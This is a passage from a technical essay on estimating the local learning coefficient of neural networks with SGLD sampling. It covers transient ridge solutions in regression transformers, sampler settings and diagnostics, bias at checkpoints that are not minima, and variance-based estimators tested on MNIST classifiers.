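| 46 | 3,300 | 7% | 73,000 | dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | 18% | 147,000 | dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | 29% | 118,000 | dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | 59% | 119,000 | Between the two |
| 362 | 28,300 | 57% | 80,000 | Ridge |

Carroll and colleagues classify the finished networks by their behavior, which puts the threshold at 362 tasks or fewer. Raventós and colleagues reported a much higher threshold, in the thousands, but they defined it by the effect of extra training data.

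The turning step increases with M throughout the transient range, as the explanation predicts, but unevenly. It barely changes between 32 and 46 tasks, then nearly triples by 64. The number of sequences per task at the turning step varies much less, from about 73,000 to 164,000. This roughly fits a simpler account, in which a network leaves ridge once it has seen each task often enough to memorize it. That account also predicts later turning steps at higher M, so the trend by itself is weak evidence for a trade-off involving the LLC.

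All these turning steps fall within the 50,000-step warm-up, when the learning rate is still rising. The learning rate at the M = 128 turning step (14,700) is almost six times the rate at the M = 16 turning step (2,570). The sum of the learning rates over all steps so far is a rough measure of how far the optimizer could have moved. This sum is 33 times as large at the M = 128 turning step as at the M = 16 one, while the step count is only 5.7 times as large. By this measure, the M = 128 network turns less than 2% of the way through training, compared with 10% by step count.

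The turning steps come in the same order whether training time is measured in steps or in summed learning rate, because all the runs share one schedule. However, their ratios change with the unit, and so does any power law fitted to them. A replication could use a warm-up of about a thousand steps, if training stays stable, or at least report its results in steps, sequences and summed learning rate.

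### Final networks, or one run through time

After locating the ridge phase, one can compare the LLCs of the solutions in two ways. The first, which Carroll and colleagues chose for their main comparison, uses the final networks of different runs. Networks with M up to 128 represent dMMSE, and the M = ∞ network represents ridge. Final networks have mostly stopped changing, so they are the most likely to be at the local minima that the definition of the LLC requires.

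This choice assumes that the M = ∞ network after 150,000 steps is as complex as the M = 64 network was when it passed near ridge at step 9,200. That may not be true, because Hoogland and colleagues found that many weights in their M = ∞ network shrank to almost zero long after it had learned to use its context, with no explicit regularization. If the same happens here, the final ridge network has more unused directions than the transient one had, and its LLC underestimates that of the transient solution.

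Raventós and colleagues found evidence that similar behavior doesn't guarantee similar parameters. They averaged the parameters of two trained networks and measured how far the averaged network's loss exceeded the mean loss of the original two. A large excess, or loss barrier, suggests that the original networks lie in separate basins. In their smaller architecture, the barrier between finite-M and M = ∞ networks was large up to about 2¹³ tasks, which is past that architecture's task diversity threshold. Networks in separate basins can have equal LLCs, but we can't assume they do. For transience, the most useful barrier to measure would be between the M = ∞ network and a checkpoint at the turning step.

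Final networks also provide no estimate of the LLC of dMMSE at high M, because no run above the threshold ends at dMMSE. The explanation holds only if the LLC of dMMSE is highest in this regime.

The alternative is to follow one run and estimate the LLC at many checkpoints, as Hoogland and colleagues did with 190 checkpoints per run. This measures the transient network itself rather than a stand-in. But the network's weights are still changing at its turning step and may not be near any minimum, so one has to assume that the estimate is meaningful there. One also has to assume that a change in the estimate comes from the switch between solutions and not from something else, such as shrinking weights.

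The M = ∞ run is a natural control for the second assumption because it has the same initial parameters and learning-rate schedule but never switches to dMMSE. Subtracting its estimate at each step removes the changes common to both runs, if those changes have the same timing and size in each.

A researcher could also combine the two approaches by taking the checkpoint at the turning step, switching its training data to M = ∞ and training until it settles. That would produce a ridge network that developed from the transient one and is better suited to LLC estimation. This still assumes that the extra training doesn't move the network to a different ridge solution.

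## Estimating the coefficient at one checkpoint

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC from an average instead of measuring volumes directly. Their procedure starts at a checkpoint w*, makes many small random changes to the parameters while the loss limits how far they can go, and records how much the loss rises:

LLC estimate = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at w*)

Here n is a number of data samples, and β is an inverse temperature, which scales how heavily the loss counts. The sampler uses only their product, nβ, called the sampling strength. If the network can change in many ways without making its predictions worse, the loss rises little and the estimate is low.

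### Why the average rise gives an exponent

The sampled parameters should follow the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ ℓₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|² )

where ℓₙ is the average loss on n samples. The first term makes high-loss parameters improbable. The second makes distant parameters improbable, and the localization strength γ controls how quickly.

To see the link to the LLC, ignore the second term for now and sort the nearby parameters by their excess loss e, the amount by which their loss exceeds the checkpoint's. When the multiplicity is 1, the volume with excess loss below e is c e^λ, so the volume at excess loss close to e is proportional to e^(λ−1). The sampler weights this volume by exp(−nβe), which makes the average excess loss

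∫ e^λ exp(−nβe) de / ∫ e^(λ−1) exp(−nβe) de = λ/(nβ)

Multiplying by nβ gives λ. The constant c cancels, so curvature does not affect the result. For the loss w⁴, the same calculation gives the correct LLC, 1/4.

Dividing the estimate by nβ also gives the sampled networks' average excess loss over the checkpoint. For example, an estimate of 30 at nβ = 30 means an average excess loss of 1.0, which is eight times the noise variance in the data of Carroll and colleagues. The LLC is the exponent in the limit of zero excess loss, so the estimate equals it only if the power law already holds at the excess loss where the networks are sampled.

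Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n, so nβ = n/log n and the height falls toward zero as n grows. Watanabe proved a theorem showing that, with this choice and the sampler confined to a bounded region, the estimator is unbiased in the limit of large n. The γ term replaces the region's hard boundary with a soft pull. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the answer stays the same for suitable values of γ, but leave the proof to future work.

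### The sampling step

SGLD is a cheap version of Langevin dynamics, which samples from a smooth distribution p by repeating one kind of step. It moves up the gradient of log p and then adds normal noise with variance ε, the step size:

Δw = (ε/2) ∇log p(w) + N(0, ε)

For the localized distribution, log p(w) is −nβℓₙ(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|² plus a constant. The gradient of |w − w*|² is 2(w − w*), and the 2 cancels the half in γ/2. The full step is therefore

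Δw = −(ε/2) [ nβ ∇ℓₘ(w) + γ(w − w*) ] + N(0, ε)

SGLD replaces the loss on all n samples with ℓₘ, the loss on a random batch of m samples, so each step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step. Averaging these batch losses over the chain gives the sampled average without extra computation. The loss at w* needs to be measured more carefully, because an error in it shifts the estimate, and running the chain longer doesn't remove that shift.

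The update that Carroll and colleagues print has no minus sign and has γ/2 in place of γ. Without the minus sign, the sampler would climb the loss and diverge from the checkpoint. Their loss traces mostly level off, so the sign error is almost certainly in the printed formula and not in the code. It is harder to tell whether the code halves γ, but this would make almost no difference at their settings. Lau and colleagues also print plus signs, but theirs are correct because their formula uses the gradient of the log likelihood instead of the loss and writes the pull toward the checkpoint as w* − w.

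### Tests on networks with known coefficients

Most of the evidence that the estimator works comes from deep linear networks. Each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, so the network multiplies its input by the product of those matrices. Many sets of matrices give the same product, which makes the loss highly degenerate. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficients of these networks.

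Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with this formula on 545 random networks, ranging from about a thousand to 100 million parameters. The estimates followed the true values across this range. They remained accurate when the sampler started from a minimum found by gradient descent, as it does with a real checkpoint, instead of from the exact solution.

Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all the optimal settings of a network, but the estimates were made at randomly chosen optimal settings, where the LLC could be higher, so the two could differ even if the estimates were accurate. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, avoided this problem by constructing optimal settings whose exact LLCs they could calculate. Some of these were the most degenerate points of a network, and others were more typical. They ran five samplers, including plain SGLD, on 100 networks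 per experiment.

Plain SGLD was accurate at the typical points but consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones, where its estimates also varied more. A larger step size didn't help much there and made more chains fail numerically. In the larger networks, two variants that adapt the step size for each parameter did better at the most degenerate points, both in accuracy and in ranking networks by their LLC. One of them, RMSProp-SGLD, divides each parameter's step size by a running measure of the size of its gradients. Both variants systematically overestimated the LLC at the typical points, which the benchmark could test only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for these overestimates.

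The bias of plain SGLD matters when comparing ridge and dMMSE because the two solutions may differ in how degenerate they are. If the sampler underestimates the coefficient by more for the more degenerate solution, the measured gap between the two coefficients will be too large.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) tests the use of small batches by comparing SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a slower sampler that computes each gradient on the full dataset and rejects some steps to correct numerical errors. On a small network with two hidden layers, the two samplers gave matching estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 samples. This suggests that batch noise adds little error in such a network, but the true LLC was unknown, so both samplers could have been wrong by the same amount.

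None of these tests used a transformer with a known LLC, because nobody can calculate a transformer's true LLC. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the LLCs of single attention heads in a four-layer language model. The LLC curves over training were consistent across step sizes with RMSProp-SGLD, but not with plain SGLD. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD returned invalid numbers, which made the failure obvious, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong value.

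Deep linear networks are also an easier case than networks in general. Their learning coefficients always equal half the local codimension, which is the number of dimensions in which moving away from the optimal set raises the loss. Losses such as w⁴ have lower coefficients than this rule gives, so the benchmark doesn't test that kind of degeneracy. The known convergence proofs for SGLD don't apply to deep linear networks with two or more layers, because the proofs assume limits on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that these networks violate those limits, and they treat the sampler's success near a minimum as an unexplained empirical fact.

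### Choosing the settings

Carroll and colleagues used one group of settings for all their runs and checkpoints:

| Setting | Value | If too small | If too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size ε | 0.00005 | The chain doesn't settle, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors raise the estimate or make the chain diverge |
| Sampling strength nβ | 30 | The chain samples far above the minimum | Stability requires smaller steps |
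| Localization strength γ | 0.01 | The chain can wander to other solutions | The pull hides the shape of the loss |
| Independent chains | 8 | The estimate is noisy | Only the cost rises |
| Steps per chain | 4,000 | The estimate is too low | The cost rises, and the chain has more time to escape |
| Discarded steps (burn-in) | 2,500 | The average includes the initial rise | Few samples remain |
| Batch size m | 1,024 | Gradient noise distorts the sampling | Only the cost rises |

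Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. They recommend tuning it with the acceptance probability from MALA, which measures how much numerical error each step introduces. SGLD doesn't reject any steps, so the probability serves only as a warning, and calculating it at one step in twenty is enough. They aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. Their written advice is to increase the step size when acceptance is below this range, but this is backwards, because low acceptance means too much numerical error, which a smaller step reduces. Their acceptance formula also defines the step size as half of SGLD's ε.

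**Sampling strength.** The theoretical choice is n/log n, which is about 72,000 for a million samples. The larger tests on deep linear networks used this value. A strength of 30 is the theoretical choice for about 150 samples, a tiny fraction of the training data. The negative log likelihood here is four times the squared error, so a strength of 30 on the squared error is equivalent to 7.5 on the negative log likelihood.

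Carroll and colleagues chose nβ = 30 after estimating the LLC over a grid of step sizes ε and values of nβ, using a small selection of runs and checkpoints. They plotted the estimates against ε and looked for plateaus, where the estimate doesn't depend on the step size. Among the settings on plateaus, they took the largest nβ, to get as close as possible to n/log n, and then the largest ε, to keep the chains short. The chains in this search had 500 burn-in steps and 1,000 draws, fewer than the final chains.

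**Localization strength.** According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the pull should let the sampler explore the minimum without reaching a neighboring one. Lau and colleagues recommend γ values from 1 to 10 for chains that escape to lower loss or diverge. Hoogland and colleagues found that estimates throughout training were stable only if the pull was strong enough. The value of 0.01 is low by comparison, but the pull's effect depends on γ relative to nβ, so γ alone is a poor measure of its strength.

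*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticizes the pull toward the checkpoint as ad hoc and proposes measuring local volume directly from a small number of samples. This avoids the long wait for a sampling chain to settle, but it gives a volume at a chosen tolerance, not an exponent.

**Chains and burn-in.** Every chain starts at the checkpoint, where the excess loss is zero, so the losses of the early samples are too low. Lau and colleagues advise discarding samples until the loss trace is flat, and warn that even a slow upward slope can indicate a serious underestimate. They discarded 90% of each chain for their deep linear networks, compared with 62.5% here. Running several chains reduces random error and lets us estimate its size.

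**Batch size.** The noise in a batch gradient adds to the noise that SGLD injects. The ratio of its variance to that of the injected noise is ε(nβ)²s²/4m, where s² is the variance of one sequence's gradient in the direction concerned. This ratio is about 0.00001 s² at the settings in the table, so batch noise is negligible unless individual gradients vary enormously. It is about 0.26 s² at an nβ of 72,000 with the step size and batch size that Lau and colleagues used for networks of 100,000 parameters. A low sampling strength therefore has a practical advantage, even though a high one is better in theory.

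**Random seeds.** Using the same batches and the same injected noise at every checkpoint makes differences between neighboring checkpoints less noisy, because their estimates share much of their random error. That shared error can still shift a whole curve in one direction, so error bars should come from repeating the full set of estimates with other seeds.

### What a chain of 4,000 steps can measure

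A quadratic loss is simple enough to show what these settings do. The following calculation uses only the settings from Carroll and colleagues and the corrected update, but it isn't in their paper.

Suppose the loss near the checkpoint is a sum of terms ½hz², one for each direction, where z is the distance moved and h is the curvature. The localized distribution of z is normal with variance 1/(nβh + γ). Multiplying the average of ½hz² by nβ gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

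½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

Without the pull, this is 1/2, the correct value for a quadratic direction. The pull lowers it, to 1/4 when h = γ/(nβ), which is about 0.0003 at these settings.

A chain needs time to reach this value. On average, each step shrinks z by a fraction (ε/2)(nβh + γ). The relaxation time, the number of steps it takes for the starting point's influence to largely fade, is roughly the inverse of that fraction. After t steps, the variance of z has reached a share 1 − exp(−ε(nβh + γ)t) of its final value. The last column below gives the average of this share over steps 2,501 to 4,000.

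| Curvature h | Final contribution | Relaxation time in steps | Contribution in the actual chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 130 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1,300 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 13,000 | 0.19 |
| 0.01 | 0.48 | 130,000 | 0.024 |
| 0.001 | 0.375 | 1,000,000 | 0.0024 |
| 0.0001 | 0.115 | 3,100,000 | 0.0002 |

Short chains therefore mostly measure directions with high curvature. A direction with curvature h below about 0.14 contributes less than half of its final amount. At much lower curvatures, the contribution is about 2.4h, even though the LLC is not supposed to depend on curvature.

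At γ = 0.01, the pull toward the checkpoint would take about 4 million steps to act by itself, so it hardly matters in a chain this short. The sampler stays near the checkpoint in the soft directions mainly because it stops early, so halving γ would change little.

High curvature also limits the estimate, because SGLD's finite step size inflates each contribution by a factor of 1/(1 − ε(nβh + γ)/4). The error is 4% at a curvature h of 100 and 60% at 1,000, and the chain diverges at about 2,700. A researcher can check whether a checkpoint is within this limit by computing the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian.

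The plateau rule doesn't detect missing soft directions. Doubling the step size doubles their contributions, but the curve still looks flat if they add 2 to an estimate of 100. A plateau shows that the stiff directions have settled and that the step size isn't yet causing large numerical errors.

The table is only a rough guide because it assumes a sum of independent quadratic terms, and real networks don't have that form. In a direction with no curvature, the sampler spreads by √(εt), or about 0.45 after 4,000 steps. Carroll and colleagues used PyTorch's default initialization, which draws the weights of a linear layer with 512 inputs from between −0.044 and 0.044. The sampler can therefore move far relative to the size of the weights. Because a network multiplies its parameters together, a direction that is flat at the checkpoint may not stay flat that far away. Soft directions could then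 contribute more than the table suggests, but the estimate would describe a wide region around the checkpoint.

In the benchmark, plain SGLD gave estimates that were too low at the most degenerate points, which agrees with the calculation. The good results at other points don't contradict it, because Lau and colleagues ran 50,000 steps in all but their smallest networks and drew each input from between −10 and 10, which gives a mean square of 33 instead of 1. Larger inputs increase the curvature in every direction that affects the output, and SGLD settles sooner in directions with more curvature.

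RMSProp-SGLD takes larger steps for parameters with small gradients, so it may reach some of the soft directions that plain SGLD misses. But it scales the step for each parameter separately, so it may not help when a soft direction is a combination of many parameters that are each stiff.

### Reading the diagnostics

Carroll and colleagues checked their chains in four ways, one of which was to look at the loss traces. Most traces appeared stable, but the chains had not converged at the final checkpoints of runs with few training tasks.

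Carroll and colleagues also used the Geweke diagnostic, which compares the average of the first 10% of the retained samples with that of the last 50% and divides the difference by its estimated random error. Values between −2 and 2 normally indicate that a chain has settled. Most chains were far outside this range. They set these results aside, arguing that the diagnostic is sensitive to tiny trends when the samples are tightly clustered.

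They introduced the relative percentage difference in its place, which divides the same difference by the overall average instead of the random error. It was below 1% for 16 of 25 test checkpoints and below 2% for 22. The exceptions were the chains that looked less settled by eye.

The relative percentage difference can be small even when the estimate is far from converged. Suppose a network has 200 directions of curvature 10 and 1,000 directions of curvature 0.001. At these settings, the first group contributes about 100 to the estimate and the second about 2. The relative percentage difference is below 0.8%, so the chain passes. But the low-curvature directions move so slowly that the estimate would keep rising for hundreds of thousands of steps, from about 103 to 475, as their contribution grew to 375.

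The large Geweke values don't prove that this happened in the transformers, but they show that many chains were still drifting, and we can't tell from a short trace where the drift would end. Carroll and colleagues had a reasonable case for calling the trends unimportant within the length of their chains, but a weaker one for treating the estimates as settled values of the LLC.

The last check was the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. Values below about 1.1 or 1.2 suggest that the chains agree. But the statistic works best when the chains start far apart, and here all eight start at the same checkpoint, so they can agree just because each has covered the same small part of the distribution.

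Successive draws are strongly correlated, so the random error can be larger than it would be with the same number of independent draws. Eight chains with 1,500 retained steps each give 12,000 draws. For directions of curvature 1, these are equivalent to about 15 independent draws under the quadratic calculation. For a network with 200 such directions, the estimate would be about 99, with a standard error of about 2.6.

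The unconverged checkpoints matter most for comparing solutions because they include the final networks trained on few tasks, which represent dMMSE. A chain that is still rising gives too low an estimate, so the LLC of dMMSE at low task diversity may be higher than the published values. Measuring the difference would require longer chains.

### Why settings don't transfer

Sampler settings that work for one network can fail for another. Lau and colleagues had to lower the step size from 0.0000005 for networks of about a thousand parameters to 0.00000002 for those with 10 million or more, and advise tuning separately for each model size. Even among networks of similar size, the same step size produced a wide range of acceptance probabilities because the local shape of the loss differed. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) also lists the need to tune the sampler for each model as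 a drawback of the estimator. Its method avoids sampling by moving along one direction at a time and measuring how quickly the network's predictions begin to change.

Copying a single setting from another paper is particularly risky because the settings act together. The regression transformers use a step size 2,500 times that of the largest deep linear networks, but a sampling strength (nβ) about 2,400 times smaller. The product of the two settings determines how fast a direction of given curvature settles, and it is almost the same for both, at about 0.0015. Taking the step size from one paper and nβ from the other would make the product wrong by a factor of more than 2,000.

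If each checkpoint has its own settings, a difference between the estimates may come from the settings. Carroll and colleagues used the same settings for every checkpoint of the regression transformers, although shared settings suit some checkpoints better than others. They described this choice as a compromise and accepted that some checkpoints might not converge.

Many researchers hope that the order of the estimates is right even if the values aren't. There is some support for this in the larger networks that Hitchcock and Hoogland tested, where the adaptive samplers ranked networks correctly at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values.

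But shared settings can also reverse the order of two solutions' estimates. Suppose solution A has 200 directions of curvature 10, and solution B has 150 directions of curvature 10 and 500 of curvature 0.01. Chains of 4,000 steps would give estimates of about 100 for A and 87 for B. Chains that had settled would give 100 for A and 317 for B.

A dMMSE network that stored its tasks in soft directions would look too simple in the same way. A researcher can test for this by running the chains at a few ridge and dMMSE checkpoints for ten or a hundred times as many steps, with the other settings unchanged. If the two sets of estimates rise by different amounts, the short chains aren't enough to tell which solution has the higher LLC.

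## Estimates at checkpoints that are not minima

The explanation of transient ridge depends on the complexity of a solution that the network later leaves. That solution may never have been a local minimum of the training loss, and the LLC is defined only at local minima. For example, the fixed-feature models of Turnbull and Simon pass close to ridge even though their squared loss has no separate minimum there.

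The estimator returns a number at any checkpoint, but subtracting the checkpoint's loss makes sense only if no nearby network has a lower loss. In the middle of training, some nearby networks usually do, and SGLD moves toward them. This lowers the average sampled loss, and therefore the estimate, however complex the solution is.

### What a slope does to the estimate

Suppose that in one direction the loss near the checkpoint is

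ℓ(z) = ℓ(0) + gz + ½hz²

where z is the distance moved, g the slope and h the curvature. The minimum is at z = −g/h, and its loss is lower than the checkpoint's by r = g²/2h. If the pull toward the checkpoint is negligible, a chain that settles will sample around this minimum, with an average loss 1/(2nβ) above it. Measured from the checkpoint instead, the estimate is

½ − nβr

The correct value is 0.5, and the estimate is too low by nβ times the amount by which the sampler can lower the loss from its value at the checkpoint. At nβ = 30, a drop of 0.1 reduces the estimate by 3, from 0.5 to −2.5.

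In a network, the halves and the recovered losses both add up across directions. A sampler started at a ridge checkpoint may be able to recover a lot of loss. Four examples of an eight-number task leave four dimensions undetermined, so ridge's expected squared error is at least 4. With 64 training tasks, dMMSE has nearly always identified the task by then, and its error is close to zero. The predictions after four, five, six and seven examples therefore contribute about (4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/16, or 0.6, to the loss gap between the two solutions. A sampler that recovered all of this would lower the estimate by about 19.

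The chains that Carroll and colleagues ran are probably too short to reach a minimum, but their estimates can still be too low. Apart from the injected noise, each step is a gradient-descent step with a learning rate of εnβ/2 = 0.00075. On a constant slope with gradient norm |g|, the loss falls by 0.00075|g|² per step, so over the retained samples it averages 2.4|g|² below its starting value. Multiplying this difference by 30 gives an error of about −73|g|² in the estimate. A gradient norm of 0.2 would lower the estimate by about 3, and a norm of 1 would lower it by about 73.

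This error can mimic the rise in complexity that the theory predicts. Training loss falls as a network moves from ridge to dMMSE, so it has further to fall at the ridge end. The estimate there can therefore be too low while the estimate at dMMSE is about right, which makes complexity appear to rise.

The extreme case is a loss with a slope and no curvature at all. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works it out for a chain that has settled under the pull. The sampled parameters are normally distributed around a point a distance nβ|g|/γ downhill from the checkpoint, and the estimate is

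−(nβ)²|g|²/γ

With a gradient norm of 0.1, nβ = 30 and γ = 10, the slope contributes −0.9 to the estimate. A true LLC can't be negative, because the low-loss region can't grow as the tolerance shrinks. A negative estimate is therefore a reliable sign of a problem, but the slope can also distort an estimate that stays positive. If 200 stiff directions contribute 100 and the slope subtracts 20, the estimate is 80, which looks ordinary.

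### Saddles and escapes

A saddle lowers the estimate even where the gradient is zero. In a direction of negative curvature, random steps move the sampler downhill on either side, and the gradient then pushes it further down. At the settings of Carroll and colleagues, a direction with curvature −0.1 contributes about −0.3, whereas one with curvature +0.1 contributes +0.19. At a curvature of −1, the contribution would be about −80 if the loss kept curving down as far as the sampler travelled. This matters because ridge at finite M could well be a saddle.

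Even at a true local minimum, a sampling chain can cross a barrier into a region with lower loss. To avoid this, Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, a shorter chain or a stronger pull toward the checkpoint, but each of these can also distort the estimate.

On a slope, the loss usually drifts down from the first steps, whereas in an escape it stays level for a while and then drops. Hoogland and colleagues plot the running estimate of each chain to catch such failures. They also found that settings that work at the end of training can fail at earlier checkpoints, so anyone studying the turning step has to calibrate there too.

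These problems also arise with samplers other than SGLD. In *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Barajas-Solano (2026) trained small networks to satisfy the heat equation and estimated their LLCs with the more elaborate No-U-Turn Sampler. The estimates settled near 9.5 for every batch size and learning rate, but those from early checkpoints were small and possibly negative. Barajas-Solano attributes this to chains that visited parameters with a lower loss than the checkpoint's. With a lower learning rate, the estimates took longer to reach 9.5. A rise in the estimated LLC early in training may therefore show only that the network is approaching a minimum.

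The same experiments show that a choice of settings can easily hide the problem. The sampler divides the loss by 2σ², where σ is an assumed error size, so a small σ acts like a large nβ. Barajas-Solano tried σ = 0.01, often got negative estimates, and settled on σ = 1, which weights the loss 10,000 times less. By the formula above, the same recovered loss then lowers the estimate by 10,000 times less, even though the checkpoints are no closer to minima.

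### Does a stronger pull help?

Hoogland and colleagues knew that most of their checkpoints were not minima, and they call it quite surprising that the procedure works at all far from one. They defend it on empirical grounds, since the estimates in their own networks were stable once the pull was strong enough, and Chen and colleagues had obtained sensible-looking estimates throughout training. They leave the theory as an open problem and suggest that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of a different function that has a critical point at the current parameters. Carroll and colleagues give the same defense for the estimates they made during training.

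Estimates that are stable across random seeds can still be inaccurate. In the regression network of Hoogland and colleagues, the standard deviation of the estimates across seeds was only 4.2, averaged over training. But an error caused by the slope of the loss at a checkpoint would recur with every seed, because every chain from that checkpoint starts on the same slope.

We can check the defense on the sloped quadratic. The table uses a curvature of 1, a slope that allows a recovery of 0.1, and nβ = 30. It assumes that the chain has settled. The correct LLC is 0.5.

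| Localization strength γ | Contribution of curvature | Contribution of slope | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.500 | −3.000 | −2.500 |
| 10 | 0.375 | −2.813 | −2.438 |
| 100 | 0.115 | −1.225 | −1.109 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | −0.172 | −0.158 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | −0.018 | −0.016 |

Strengthening the pull does shrink the error, but it shrinks the quantity of interest along with it. For a strong pull, the estimate for a whole network is approximately

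(nβ/γ) × (half the sum of the curvatures − nβ|g|²)

so γ only rescales the result and can't change its sign. The estimate ends up close to zero, where it would vary little between runs, and it never gets near 0.5. What remains is a mixture of curvature and slope, and the LLC is supposed to be independent of both.

This matters at the settings Hoogland and colleagues used. For their regression network, they list a coefficient of 0.01 for both the loss gradient and the pull in each step. A settled quadratic direction with curvature h then contributes ½ · h/(h + 1) to the estimate instead of ½, which is 0.25 at a curvature of 1 and 0.05 at a curvature of 0.1. If a network's curvatures fell during training while its LLC stayed the same, these estimates would still fall.

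The pull can't explain why the estimates of Carroll and colleagues were stable, because it has little effect in such short chains. On a linear slope with a gradient norm of 0.2, a chain that ran until the pull balanced the slope would give an estimate of −3,600, compared with −3 after 4,000 steps. With short chains, the estimate therefore depends partly on chain length, just as the estimates of Hoogland and colleagues depend partly on γ.

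The sampler follows the gradient of the original loss, so it doesn't sample from the loss minus its linear term at the checkpoint. That function has a critical point at the checkpoint, and it is the obvious candidate if, as suggested, the estimator measures the LLC of another function.

### An estimate without a baseline

The trouble comes from subtracting the checkpoint's loss, so one response is to find an estimator that subtracts nothing. Near a minimum, the excess loss of the sampled networks follows a gamma distribution. The usual estimator relies on its mean, λ/(nβ), but its variance, λ/(nβ)², also contains the LLC:

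LLC ≈ (nβ)² × variance of the sampled loss

Adding a constant to every loss leaves the variance unchanged, so the estimator needs no baseline. Imai (2019) proposed it in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* and proved that it converges to the learning coefficient as the amount of data grows. Imai also warned that random error can reverse the order of two models' estimates, which is a serious problem when comparing solutions.

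Using the variance doesn't remove the effect of a slope, as Cai points out, because moving along a slope changes the loss. In the purely linear case, the variance estimate is +(nβ)²|g|²/γ, the same size as the usual estimate but with the opposite sign. On the sloped quadratic from the table above, the variance estimate is 0.50 at γ = 0.01, which is the correct value. At γ = 100 it is 0.85, of which 0.82 comes from the slope.

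So the method works on this quadratic if the pull is weak and the chain has time to reach the minimum and settle there. It then gives the LLC of that minimum. For a ridge checkpoint with an open path down to dMMSE, it would give the LLC of dMMSE and no information about ridge.

Mini-batches cause a further problem, and Cai's paper is mainly about solving it. The measured loss of a network varies from batch to batch even if the parameters stay fixed. This noise adds to the variance, and the factor (nβ)² then magnifies it. Cai's remedy is to evaluate each sampled network on N separate batches and use the spread among them to estimate the noise:

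corrected variance = (nβ)² × (variance of the networks' average losses − average of s²/N)

Here s² is the variance among the N batch losses of one network. Cai proves that the correction is right on average for any path the chain takes, even if the chain hasn't settled. The evaluation batches must not influence the chain, so the losses from the gradient batches can't be reused, as they usually are to save computation.

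Cai first tried the method on two losses whose LLC is exactly 1/2, with nβ = 10,000 and noise added to every reading:

| Estimator | Loss u² | Loss u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, exact minimum as baseline | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Mean, lowest noisy loss on the path as baseline | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Variance, corrected | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The corrected values are close to the 0.55 and 0.42 that Cai calculated for this sampling strength. The u² value differs from 1/2 because the step size is finite, and the u²v² value differs because u²v² has a multiplicity of 2 and converges very slowly. The uncorrected variance contains 6.25 units of noise. The lowest-loss baseline fails because the lowest of some 70,000 noisy readings is about 0.001 below the true minimum, which becomes about 10 units when multiplied by 10,000.

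Both chains started away from the minimum, with each coordinate at 0.2. Using the starting loss as the baseline, as the standard estimator does, would give about −400 for u². The corrected variance works well from this start, but the pull toward the starting point was very weak compared with the loss, so the chain could reach the minimum. A network with many thousands of parameters is a harder test.

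### Five digit classifiers

Cai trained five small networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, for 100 epochs each. An epoch is one pass through the training images. At each checkpoint, five chains supplied the samples for every estimator, with nβ again set to 10,000. The table gives averages over the five networks.

| Estimator | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, checkpoint's loss as baseline | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
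| Mean, lowest loss on the path | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Mean, lowest loss on the final checkpoint's path | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| Variance, corrected | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

The rows that use a mean come from the same samples and differ only in the baseline subtracted, yet one rises through training and the others fall. A researcher would conclude that the networks became more complex if the baseline were the checkpoint's loss, but simpler if it were the lowest loss on the path. Judged by the corrected variance, complexity fell and then rose again.

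The training losses help to explain this. Dividing −3,161 by 10,000 shows that at epoch 1 the sampled networks had an average loss 0.32 below the checkpoint's loss of 0.79, because the chains had continued the training. The average estimate with this baseline stayed negative until epoch 8. At the sampling strength of Carroll and colleagues, a 0.32 drop in loss would lower the estimate by only about 9 units, but that could still distort a comparison between two solutions.

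At epoch 100 the path's own minimum is the wrong baseline. The checkpoint's loss was 0.016, and the lowest average loss along the path was about 0.045, so the chains never returned to their starting loss. A sensible compromise is to subtract the lower of the two losses at each checkpoint. This gives rising estimates of 235, 253 and 373, although an even lower loss that neither the checkpoint nor the chain reached could change that trend again.

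In all five networks, the corrected variance fell by 86% to 88%, reached its lowest value between epochs 37 and 49, and then rose by 28% to 39%. This result depends on the noise correction, which removes 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. Without the correction, the estimate falls from epoch 40 to epoch 100 in every network.

The result is less reliable as a claim about complexity. Cai repeated the measurement with the localization radius, 1/√γ, at half, twice and four times its main value. The late rise appeared in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and radius, but the values depended heavily on the radius. At epoch 40, the corrected variance was 65 at the smallest radius and 840 at the largest. The LLC has only one value at a given minimum, so at least most of these numbers cannot be LLCs.

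The main radius is also very large. Cai set it to the typical size of a weight in the network, and the samples did spread about that far in each coordinate. A typical sample was therefore about as far from the checkpoint as a network with all its weights at zero, which is hard to call local. The radius also changes with the size of the weights, so it differs between checkpoints from different epochs.

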